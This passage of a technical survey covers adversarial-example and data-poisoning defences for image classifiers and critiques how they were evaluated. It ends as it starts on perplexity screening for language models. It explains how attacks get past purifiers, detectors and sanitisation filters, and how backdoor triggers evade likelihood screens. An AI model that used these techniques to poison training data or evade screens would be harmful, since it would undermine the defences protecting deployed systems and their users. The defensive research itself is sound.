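Keeping the weights secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and designed images to get past all of them. Those images also got past the defender's autoencoders, which the attackers had never seen. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on digits and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. It needed somewhat larger changes than an attack on an undefended classifier. The straight-line distance between the original and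 altered images was 2.25 against 1.64 on digits and 0.45 against 0.30 on CIFAR-10, still small enough to leave the subject recognisable.

They also broke APE-GAN, whose generator takes a possibly altered image and outputs a cleaned one. The attack succeeded on every image. On average, the attacked images were a distance of 4.3 from the originals and APE-GAN's "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away, so the generator was amplifying the attacker's changes.

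In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors. Many of the ten failed even against an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use. They concluded that researchers had built detectors around properties wrongly thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples.

### Detectors that use the discriminator

In 2018, Santhanam and Grnarova proposed Cowboy, a defence that uses both halves of a GAN. They found that the discriminator scored attacked images lower than real ones across several attacks and datasets. Cowboy uses this score to detect attacks, and uses the discriminator and generator together to move suspicious images back towards the real data. But GAN training does not guarantee a low score for every altered image, because the score reflects only the relative densities of real and generated data.

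Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, had the discriminator judge whether an input is plausible as an example of the class the classifier assigned to it. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a 6 so that the classifier reads it as a 7. An ordinary discriminator may accept the picture because it is still a plausible digit. A detector that takes the classifier's answer into account can flag it because it is a very implausible 7.

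Their discriminator therefore has two outputs, the probability D(x) that the image is real and a probability for each class. The detector combines them:

score = log D(x) + log P(predicted class | x)

A low score triggers an alarm. Another possible measure is the smallest distance between the input and any image the generator can produce for the predicted class.

The researchers measured performance only at false-alarm rates below 20%, because a screen with more false alarms would be of little use. The table converts their results into the average detection rate over that range against a strong version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Random guessing would average 10%.

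| Detector | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN, not class-conditional | 49% | 29% |
| Class-conditional, generator only | 76% | 9% |
| Class-conditional, discriminator only | 96% | 94% |
| Class-conditional, both | 96% | 90% |

The discriminator score also did best on a collection of photographs in 200 classes, at 77%. The generator was useless on CIFAR-10 because it couldn't rebuild clean photographs either, so a large distance didn't distinguish attacked photographs from clean ones. It also took about 13 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator.

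In those tests the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Wang and colleagues also ran a white-box test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with the threshold set so that 14% of clean images were falsely flagged. An attacker who didn't know about the detector almost never got an image past both it and the classifier, but one who did could get every image past both if there was no limit on how much the image could be changed.

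The second result is weaker evidence against the defence than it seems, because an attacker with no limit on changes can turn any image into any other. The attacker also needed larger changes to beat the whole system than to beat the classifier alone, so the detector did make evasion harder. But the discriminator is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can compute how to raise its score just as easily as how to fool the classifier. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack takes hundreds of steps and detection only one, but this gives little protection because a few hundred steps on a small image take very little time.

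### Why hidden gradients are not robustness

In tests, Defense-GAN and PixelDefend seemed to resist even attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that these tests measured how hard an attack was to compute, not whether one existed.

An attack like Carlini–Wagner relies on the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. A defence obfuscates its gradients if it makes this information missing, wrong or too noisy to use. This can happen when the defence includes an abrupt operation such as rounding, makes random choices, or repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

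Hiding the gradient doesn't make a classifier robust, as a small example shows. Suppose each input is a single number, and the classifier answers "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" from 0.5 upwards. To turn an input of 0.42 into a "dog", an attacker has to add 0.08. Now suppose a purifier first rounds every input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to 0.42 still gives 0.4 after rounding, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it makes no progress. But inputs from 0.45 upwards now round to at least 0.5, so an attacker who knows about the rounding needs to add only 0.03.

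The attacker can find the direction again by ignoring the rounding when calculating it, because the rounded number is always close to the original. The same idea works on many purifiers. A purifier has to return an image similar to its input, or it would ruin clean images. A change to the purified image that would fool the classifier is therefore a good guide to changing the original. Each step is slightly inaccurate, but the errors matter less over many steps.

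Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that these defences withstood white-box attackers, but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially, and stayed within the limits the designers had set for attackers.

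They also listed signs that a test has been fooled in this way:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Black-box attackers do better than white-box attackers, who could always ignore their extra knowledge.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.

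Defense-GAN's published results contain at least two of these signs. First, attacks on classifier A with clothing images were less effective when the attacker knew everything. With the same kind of attack and the same size of change, the classifier kept 87.9% accuracy against that attacker, but only 47.9% or 58.6% against attackers who used a substitute model. Second, the Carlini–Wagner attack left almost all digits correctly classified, even though it had no limit on how much it could change them.

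PixelDefend's designers tried to attack their own defence, but the gradients vanished, and the 100 images they produced in ten hours of computing failed to fool it. They took this as evidence that images that could fool it are hard to find, but invited others to try. Athalye and colleagues then attacked PixelDefend in front of an ordinary classifier, within the limit of 8 levels, and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%. In their tests, adversarial training, which does not hide gradients, kept 47% accuracy at the same limit. Putting PixelDefend in front of the adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

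### Why Defense-GAN fails in principle

The new attack fooled Defense-GAN on 45% of digits, leaving an accuracy of 55%. Athalye and colleagues nevertheless argued that the idea behind Defense-GAN gives 0% accuracy, because the generator can produce adversarial examples.

Defense-GAN assumes that its generator cannot draw an attacked image. But a generator that can draw every normal style of handwriting can draw a huge number of slightly different 7s, and the classifier will be wrong about some of them. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's images for ones that looked like a given test digit but that the classifier got wrong, and they found one every time. On average, these images differed from the originals by only about one and a half times as much as adversarial examples for an undefended classifier.

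If Defense-GAN's search worked perfectly, then given one of these images it would find the z that produced it and return exactly the same image, which the classifier would then get wrong. The alarm would not go off either, because the distance between the input and the returned image would be zero.

The real search stops after a fixed number of steps and returns an image slightly different from the one it received. This difference often breaks the attack, so much of the remaining 55% comes from an error in the defence. Relying on that error is unsafe because a better search algorithm could make the system less robust, and an attacker may learn to predict the error.

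The argument applies to any purifier that leaves normal-looking images alone. Such a purifier works only if the classifier is right about all the images the generative model treats as normal, and making classifiers that reliable was the original problem. A purifier can still remove changes that look like noise, so an attacker has to find a more natural-looking change. In these experiments, that was usually possible with modest extra effort.

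The same objection holds for familiarity scores that don't come from a generative model. At the same conference, Ma and colleagues presented a score based on how far an input lies from its neighbours in the classifier's internal features. They hadn't intended it as a defence, but it was unusually high for the attacked images they studied and looked like a reliable sign of adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then created images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, without taking the score into account. A detector based on the score labelled 97% of these images harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

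### Is detecting attacks easier than classifying them correctly?

If computing time doesn't matter, rejecting attacked inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Under that condition, Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a defence that rejects attacks up to a given size can be converted into one that classifies correctly under attacks up to half that size.

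Take a detector that gives each input either a label or a rejection. Call it robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier does the following:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
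2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

This classifier is correct whenever the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 and the detector is robust on x at distance ε. To see why, consider the three steps in turn. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂ and the search finds an accepted input x′, then

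distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x, and its label is correct. And the classifier never has to guess, because the original image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it.

The classifier is therefore correct under attacks of size ε/2 on at least as large a share of images as the detector handles at ε. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for any proper measure of distance. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who pastes a visible patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy that inequality.

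Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes. If valid messages are far enough apart that a receiver can detect up to ten errors, the receiver can correct up to five by choosing the nearest valid message.

A similar construction works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. However, the detector may reject more clean images.

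### What the cost of the search means

The search in the second step limits the conclusion. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. A gradient-based search is much faster but may miss an accepted image even when one exists. Nobody could run the classifier in the proof, so a good practical detector need not lead to a good practical classifier. Detection might be easier than classification when computing time is limited.

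Tramèr thinks it unlikely that this loophole explains much. The classifier in his proof uses no more training data than the detector, and evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the training images while doing much worse on new ones. For the loophole to matter, extra computation at the time of use would have to make up for what seems to be a shortage of training examples. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what researchers currently know how to do, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

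The result is most useful for checking whether a claim is believable. For example, a claim that a detector is 90% robust on CIFAR-10 to changes of 8 levels implies that there is a classifier, however slow, that is 90% robust to changes of 4 levels. The best classifier trained without extra data had reached about 79% at 4 levels, so the claim about the detector is stronger than it may seem.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. For detectors that reported only error rates, he used a cautious estimate:

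robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate + error rate on clean images)

The table shows four of the claims. Distances are straight-line distances between images, except in the last row, where each value can change by at most 8 levels.

| Detector | Images | Claimed accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2018 | Digits, ε = 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
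| Miller and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10, ε = 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | at least 66% | 79% |

The claim in the last row is believable by this standard, though the check can't confirm it. The claim in the row above fails the check, even though the detector's designers used adaptive attacks. On digits, they reported catching at least 95% of attacks with changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace a 4 with a real image of a 9. A detector that rejected real 9s would be useless, so the adaptive attack must have been too weak.

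Most of the other detectors were tested only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to them. The results show that they can detect those attacks, which may help against an unsophisticated attacker, but their designers claimed that they were robust in general.

Defences with a mathematical guarantee fit Tramèr's result closely. One certified classifier guaranteed the right answer on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4 levels. A certified detector guaranteed a correct label or a rejection on 37% for changes of up to 8 levels. When the changes could be twice as large, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector. A weak attack can't inflate guaranteed figures, so the agreement is good evidence that the option to reject has so far about doubled the size of change a defence can handle at a similar success rate.

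### Purifying inputs with diffusion models

Diffusion models revived purification because they can rebuild photographs that Defense-GAN's generator could not. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure. Like PureGen's diffusion purifier, it adds noise to an image and then removes it, but it does this to each input while the classifier is in use. The noise should hide the attacker's faint pattern but not the subject of the picture.

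Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure achieved about 71% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. This was several percentage points higher than comparable adversarially trained classifiers. Unlike adversarial training, DiffPure didn't require retraining the classifier or depend on the type of attack.

DiffPure also had two of the features that obfuscate gradients, since it runs a network many times in a row and draws fresh noise each time. An attacker has to work backwards through the whole chain and average over many random runs. The original tests approximated this. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim tested DiffPure with more accurate gradients and more averaging, and its accuracy with the same size of classifier fell to about 47%. Adversarially trained classifiers of that size kept more than 60%, which reversed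 the original ranking.

In DiffBreak (2025), Andre Kassis and colleagues found errors in how earlier software computed gradients through the purifier, and they objected to how researchers counted successes. The usual test purifies each attacked image once. But the purifier's noise is different every time, so an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs to succeed only once. If the system has an 80% chance of classifying an attacked image correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of being right ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

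Purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote closes this gap, and Kassis and colleagues found that it restored some robustness. They then reported a different attack that also defeated the vote. A payment system that locks an account after one failed attempt would face less of this risk than a public website that accepts unlimited uploads, but an attacker could still practise on a copy of the payment system.

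Diffusion models have been more helpful for adversarial training than for purification. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues used one to generate tens of millions of extra images and trained a large classifier on attacked versions of them. The classifier reached about 71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the limit of 8 levels, roughly what DiffPure had originally claimed. This fits Tramèr's view that robust classifiers lack data. The method is also easier to test than purification, because the diffusion model is used only before the classifier is deployed, which leaves no purifier whose gradients could mislead testers.

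## Can these models find poisoned training examples?

False alarms usually do less harm when screening a training set than when screening live inputs. The hard part is deciding what counts as normal. A generative model trained on a poisoned dataset may learn the poison too, so many defences start from a small set of examples the defender trusts. They then keep or discard each remaining example, unlike purifiers such as PureGen, which alter every example and keep them all.

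### De-Pois

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, used one GAN to enlarge the trusted set and another to judge the rest of the data. They wanted a screen that works without knowing the type of attack or which model the data is for. In their main tests, the trusted examples made up 20% of the dataset. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a conditional GAN on the trusted examples, so that it can generate new examples for any label.
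2. Have another model, the authenticator, predict the label of each generated example, and feed its error back into the GAN's training. For images the authenticator is a classifier. For house prices it is a regression model.
3. Add generated examples to the trusted ones until the combined set is as large as the original dataset.
4. Train a conditional Wasserstein GAN on the combined set and keep its critic.
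5. Compute the critic's scores on the combined set and use them to set a threshold.
6. Score every untrusted example together with its label, and discard those below the threshold.

The method includes an authenticator because a GAN trained on few examples tends to produce samples with little variety. On CIFAR-10, the authenticator improved the FID of the generated images from 51.0 to 15.2. It also raised detection accuracy by at least three points, and using a Wasserstein GAN instead of an ordinary GAN in step 4 raised accuracy by at least five points.

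Chen and colleagues call the critic a "mimic model" and describe it as imitating a classifier trained on clean data. This overstates what it does, because the critic is trained without such a classifier and doesn't predict labels. It scores how real an example looks for its label, compared with the second generator's output. Its training therefore doesn't guarantee that poisoned examples get low scores, for the same reason that an ordinary discriminator can give an unfamiliar image a high score.

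### Setting the threshold

The critic's scores on the combined set roughly follow a bell curve, so the threshold comes from their mean and standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 these were −0.5726 and 0.2109:

threshold = −0.5726 − 1.96 × 0.2109 = −0.986

Chen and colleagues chose −1.96 to match a significance level of 5%, but that value cuts off 5% of a bell curve only if the test rejects both very low and very high scores. De-Pois rejects only low ones, so its threshold should flag about 2.5% of clean examples. A one-sided 5% test would use −1.645, which gives a threshold of −0.920. The published version therefore accepts poison that scores between −0.986 and −0.920, which the one-sided test would reject. The choice between these thresholds matters much less than whether the poison scores low.

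### How much poison did it catch?

The table shows the results with 20% trusted data and one poisoned example for every five clean ones. In the clean-label attack, the attacker altered pictures of ships so that a classifier would mistake a particular frog for a ship. Recall is the share of the "positive" class that the screen identified correctly. Precision is the share of examples it labelled positive that were in fact positive, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

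| Attack and data | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Accuracy of best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.909 (Deep-kNN) |
| GAN-made poison, CIFAR-10 | 0.783 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.636 (centroid filter) |
| Flipped labels, points in a plane | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.840 (Sever) |
| Regression attack, house prices | 0.838 | 0.980 | 0.910 | 0.886 (DUTI) |

Chen and colleagues report average accuracy and F1 above 0.9, but the four rows here average 0.855 for accuracy and 0.873 for F1. Still, De-Pois was the only method they considered suitable for all four attacks, and it beat the specialised defences on two of them.

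The regression result looks respectable, but the three figures together imply that the screen hardly worked. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the precision:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.910 × 0.980 / 1.050 = 0.849

The screen wrongly accepted nearly nine in ten examples of the negative class, as its recall (0.980), precision (0.849) and accuracy (0.838) together imply. If s is the positive class's share of the test set, the screen wrongly rejected 0.020s and wrongly accepted 0.980s × (1/0.849 − 1), or 0.174s. An accuracy of 0.838 means that these errors add up to 0.162, so s is about 0.84. The negative class is then about 16% of the test set, and the wrongly accepted examples are about 14.5% of the whole test set.

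With one poisoned example for every five clean ones, 83% of the data is clean, so the larger class is probably the clean one. If so, De-Pois accepted almost all the poisoned examples. A screen that accepted every example would have had an accuracy of 0.833 and an F1 of 0.909, almost the same as De-Pois's scores.

This inference is approximate because it combines rounded averages over five runs. The same calculation for the clean-label attack also gives a clean share of about 84%, with roughly half of the poison missed. For flipped labels it gives 77%, with about one in six missed. For the GAN-made poison it gives 36%, which doesn't fit the stated mix, so either that test used a different mix or the averages are too rough for the calculation. A direct count of missed poison would have removed this uncertainty.

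### When trusted data is scarce or tainted

De-Pois depends heavily on its trusted set. When Chen and colleagues cut it from 5% of the dataset to 0.5%, average accuracy and F1 fell from about 90% to about 70%. Mixing some poison into the trusted set lowered performance by about ten points on average, and performance dropped quickly once more than 20% of the set was poisoned. The method also did worse when the trusted set lacked some classes, because the generator can't produce a class it wasn't trained on.

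These conditions limit where the method is useful. A company with 50,000 user-submitted images would need people to verify 10,000 of them to match the 20% trusted share in the main tests. Training is also slow. On an ordinary graphics card, generating 500 CIFAR-10 images took 544 seconds, and training the critic took 654 seconds per 500 images. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, a full CIFAR-10 run with 20% trusted data would take about 30 hours. After training, scoring 1,000 images takes a tenth of a second.

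### One discriminator per class

Smutny (2025) tried a simpler design for classes that are especially important to protect. For each digit, he trained a separate GAN on 1,000 MNIST images of that digit and used its discriminator to check new images with that label. The design has no authenticator or second GAN, but the defender still needs clean examples of the class.

To test for wrong labels, he gave each discriminator 500 images of its own digit and 4,500 of the others. The discriminator for 0 clearly separated 0s from other digits, but most of the rest separated their own digits less clearly. The discriminator for 4 gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s. This may be because the generator for 4 had become good at drawing 4s, which would lower the scores of real 4s but not those of 1s or 9s. If someone slipped 9s into the training set under the label 4, they would pass this screen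 more easily than genuine 4s.

He also added patterns to correctly labelled digits, as in a clean-label attack. The screen flagged any image that scored below the average for clean images of the same digit. It caught every altered image once the alterations reached a size of 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the digit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is 20–30% of the range, which is too large to be stealthy. In a separate test with alterations of only 0.01, the attack on a simple classifier still became more successful as the number of poisoned images rose.

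The threshold also produces many false alarms. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of all clean images fall below the threshold. Smutny argues that false alarms do little harm because they only mean more images for a person to review. That is reasonable for a few per cent of a dataset, but a screen that sends half the clean images to a reviewer saves little work. A more lenient threshold would save more work but miss smaller alterations. Even with the threshold at zero, the discriminators struggled to find any poison below a size of 0.1. Smutny recommends using them only as a first layer alongside other defences.

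### Poison trained to pass a discriminator

An attacker can train a GAN as well. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, built a generator called pGAN that makes poison with two aims: looking genuine and damaging a classifier. It plays against a discriminator D and a classifier C at once:

min over G, max over D and C of α V(D, G) + (1 − α) W(C, G)

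V is the usual conditional GAN formula, so minimising it produces realistic examples. W is the negative of the classifier's training loss on a mixture of genuine and poisoned data, so minimising it harms the classifier. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off between the two. At α = 1 the generator is an ordinary conditional GAN, and at α = 0 it is trained only to do as much damage as possible, however easy its examples are to detect.

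Muñoz-González and colleagues tested pGAN on a classifier that separates 3s from 5s. The poisoned images were labelled 5 and tended to look like a 5 with some features of a 3. The defender used 500 trusted images of each digit to build a filter that discards images too far from their nearest trusted neighbours. With α at 0.1 and 40% of the training set poisoned, the classifier's error rose from 2.5% to more than 12% despite the filter. The attack raised the error less when α was larger.

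The filter was set to discard about 5% of genuine images, but it discarded a smaller share of the poison whenever α was 0.1 or more. Genuine handwriting includes some very oddly written 5s, while the generator mostly produced images similar to the common ones in the data. The poison therefore looked more normal than the real images, and filtering slightly raised its share of the training set.

Poisoning 40% of a dataset is unrealistic in most settings, but a narrower attack on a classifier for all ten digits poisoned only 4%. It raised the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%. Overall error rose only slightly, so a routine accuracy check might not have revealed the attack.

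Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois against pGAN, with α set to 0.5, and it did worse against pGAN than against any other attack they tried. Even so, pGAN's generator was trained to fool its own discriminator, not the critic in De-Pois. An attacker who knew about De-Pois could train a similar critic on similar data and use it to make poisoned examples that score above the threshold. No published test of De-Pois covers that attack.

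### Getting past sanitisation filters

Data sanitisation means removing examples that look anomalous before training. To find out whether it could stop a determined attacker, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison to pass five common filters:

| Filter | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Distance | Examples far from the average of their class |
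| Slab | Examples far from that average along the line between the two classes |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Subspace | Examples that the data's main directions of variation describe badly |
| Nearest neighbour | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Each of the five filters removed the most suspicious 5% of every class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. For the Enron emails, adding about 124 poisoned messages to 4,137 clean ones raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. The same share of poison raised a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%. Both results are for whichever filter worked best against the attack.

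Part of the method is to place the poisoned examples in tight clusters. The nearest-neighbour filter accepts a strange email if it has several near-copies, because each copy then has near neighbours that a single strange email would lack. Clusters also help against the loss and subspace filters, because a group of similar examples pulls the fitted model towards itself. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken the attack when the target is a two-class linear classifier and the filter is fixed and of a suitable shape. In that case, two distinct poisoned examples, one per class and repeated as needed, can have the same effect as a more varied set. The attacker can hide the repetition by adding a little random noise to the copies.

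Class averages barely move when an attacker adds only 3%, so the distance and slab filters need a different approach. The attacker treats their limits as constraints and searches for the most damaging examples that satisfy them. The fastest version works backwards:

1. Choose a bad model for the defender to end up with. One way is to train on the clean data plus test examples with flipped labels.
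2. Find poisoned examples, within the filters' limits, for which this bad model is the best fit to the combined data.

The second step uses the fact that training stops where the gradients cancel:

sum of gradients on clean data + sum of gradients on poison = 0

Once the bad model is fixed, the attacker only has to choose poison that balances the equation. The full equation also has a term for regularisation, a penalty on large weights. This attack took 27 seconds to raise the error on Enron to 17%, while an attack that followed the test error directly took 286 minutes.

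The conditions favoured the attackers, who knew the clean training data and the test data and were targeting linear classifiers. The experiments represented each email only as a list of word counts, so a human reader might have noticed that the poisoned emails were gibberish. The loss filter also limited the damage considerably when the attackers guessed the defender's training method wrong.

None of the five filters used a generative model. Clustering the poisoned examples wouldn't directly affect De-Pois, because De-Pois fits its critic to trusted data. The constrained search would be easier to adapt to De-Pois, since requiring the critic's score to exceed −0.986 just adds another constraint. An attacker with a good copy of the critic could compute how to satisfy that constraint, as evasion attackers do with detectors.

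### Why poison need not be unlikely

Attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy have to change the model a lot, which gives them some reason to use unusual examples. Backdoors and other targeted attacks require a much smaller change. Koh and colleagues report that earlier researchers showed about 50 poisoned examples can be enough to cause an error on one chosen test image.

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any screen that scores one example at a time. Suppose an attacker adds 50 photographs of one employee wearing a certain style of sunglasses to a face-recognition dataset of 10,000 photographs. Each added photograph is genuine, correctly labelled and similar to many others. The only oddity is that, across the dataset, nearly all the photographs with those sunglasses show the same person. A perfect model of normal photographs would give each added one an ordinary likelihood,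 and the classifier could still learn to associate the sunglasses with that employee.

Even an artificial trigger may not lower an image's likelihood, because generative models tend to assign higher likelihoods to plain images than to detailed ones. A plain 5-by-5-pixel sticker replaces 75 pixel values across three colour channels. At the rates Nalisnick and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 photographs and flat colours, covering an area of average detail could raise the log-likelihood by roughly 200 bits, minus the reduction caused by the sticker's edges. The poisoned photograph might then seem more normal than the original. A faint, irregular pattern would probably lower the likelihood, as PixelDefend's experiments with altered inputs suggest.

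Koh and colleagues point out that clean-label poison can fool a human expert and still look like a statistical outlier, so a generative screen could catch some of it.

### What a guarantee requires

For some simple filters, a defender can calculate a limit on the damage from any poison that gets through. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, did this for a defender who discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier. If the attacker adds poison equal to a fraction f of the clean data, the classifier's average loss on the clean data is at most about

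min over θ of [average clean loss of θ + f × highest loss of θ on any example the filter allows]

where θ is a possible setting of the classifier's weights. To see why, pick any θ. The worst poison for it consists of copies of the allowed example that it handles worst. Training finds the weights with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so its result can't have a higher total than θ. Losses are never negative, so the clean part is no larger than the total. For example, if some θ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any allowed example, 30% poison can't push the loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

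The table shows the error rates with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. Without poison, the error was about 1% on both datasets.

| Images | Filter uses the true class averages | Filter uses averages of the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | at most 4% in attacks, certified below 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | at most 4% in attacks, certified below 10% | 22% |

The gap between the columns shows how much a trusted reference can help. When the defender computes the averages from poisoned data, the attacker can shift them and then place examples well outside the original limits. A real defender never knows the true averages but could estimate them from trusted examples, which should take far fewer examples than training a GAN. At poisoning levels of 5% or less, even the filter fitted to poisoned data protected the classifier on both datasets.

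A trusted reference doesn't help on every dataset. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even when the filter used the true averages. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker has many ways to build a damaging example that passes the filter. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies similar filters for models that keep learning from new examples, with the filters fitted to clean data that the attacker can't touch. It proves that a strict enough filter stops any attacker from steering the model to certain targets. Which targets are out of reach depends on their position relative to the class averages.

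The certificates also assume that the dataset is large, that the filter doesn't discard important clean examples, and that the loss is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck in a bad solution. Neural networks don't meet the last condition. The calculation requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage rather than for certifying a deployed model. The certificates limit average loss, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. A GAN-based screen would need its own bound on the worst example its critic accepts, which is hard to compute for a neural network.

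### Inspecting what the classifier has learned

Other defences train the classifier on the suspect data and then examine the features it has learned. A classifier that has learned a backdoor must respond to the trigger somehow, so poisoned examples may stand out in its features even when the images look ordinary. This could detect the sunglasses trigger, which a realism score would miss.

Activation clustering, which *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes along with other filters, records the features of every training example and sorts the examples into groups. In the usual form, the defender does this within each class and treats an unusually small group as suspect. The spectral-signature method finds the direction v in which the features of a class vary most and scores each example by how far it lies along that direction:

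score = ((features − class average) · v)²

The defender discards the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. Neither method needs trusted data, but both work only if the poison changes the features enough to be detected.

Deep-kNN, which outperformed De-Pois on clean-label poison, also works on features. It discards an example if most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. Its accuracy was 0.909 with 20% trusted data and 0.915 with 5%, while De-Pois's fell from 0.869 to 0.756. Inspecting features worked better on the only attack where the two approaches were compared directly, but that attack targets the classifier's features, which gives Deep-kNN a natural advantage. Chen and colleagues didn't include a trigger-based backdoor in their main comparison.

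Feature-based defences against backdoors have done poorly in recent tests. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, clustering caught none of the poisoned images and spectral signatures had an AUROC of 0.545, barely above chance. That 10% is as many images as a whole class contains, so if all the poisoned images carried the same label, they would make up about half of that class and there would be no small group to find. This could explain the clustering result, but the paper has no explanation for the spectral one.

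*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested both methods on a system that recognises spoken commands. The last column of the table below is calculated for a dataset that starts with 10% poison.

| Defence | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success afterwards | Share of poison left, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 12.3% |
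| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% | 5.5% |

Activation clustering slightly increased the proportion of poisoned recordings in the dataset, because it removed clean recordings at almost six times the rate of poisoned ones. Spectral signatures removed most of the poisoned recordings, but the backdoor worked as well as before. A high detection rate is therefore not enough to show that a defence works. The defender also has to retrain the classifier and measure whether the attack still succeeds. Chen and colleagues' detection scores for De-Pois don't show whether an attack would still succeed after retraining.

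Poor settings explain some failures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that for models of computer code, the usual settings were not the best in more than two-thirds of attack scenarios. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily tell which settings to use. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a more basic weakness in methods that compare examples with one another. Their performance depends on how much data there is, and it drops when the clean and poisoned groups are very unequal in size. A few poisoned examples may not stand out as a group, while too many can look like part of the class.

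*SoK* (2025), the broadest evaluation, reviewed 183 backdoor defences and re-tested 15 of them against five attacks, including BadNets and Narcissus. Defences that looked strong on easy datasets did substantially worse on harder ones and against attackers who knew about the defence. The defences' designers had rarely tested them against clean-label poison and almost never against adaptive attacks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise identifies modern clean-label attacks as a practical limit and recommends testing against them. De-Pois and the single-digit discriminators have the same gap in their evidence, so their published detection rates were measured against attackers who didn't know about the defences.

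## Does likelihood screening work for text and language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes an exact likelihood for any passage. An operator can use that likelihood to screen the prompts users send to a chatbot or the documents collected for training. This screening catches gibberish fairly well but rarely catches fluent attacks.

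### Perplexity and short windows

The usual score is perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

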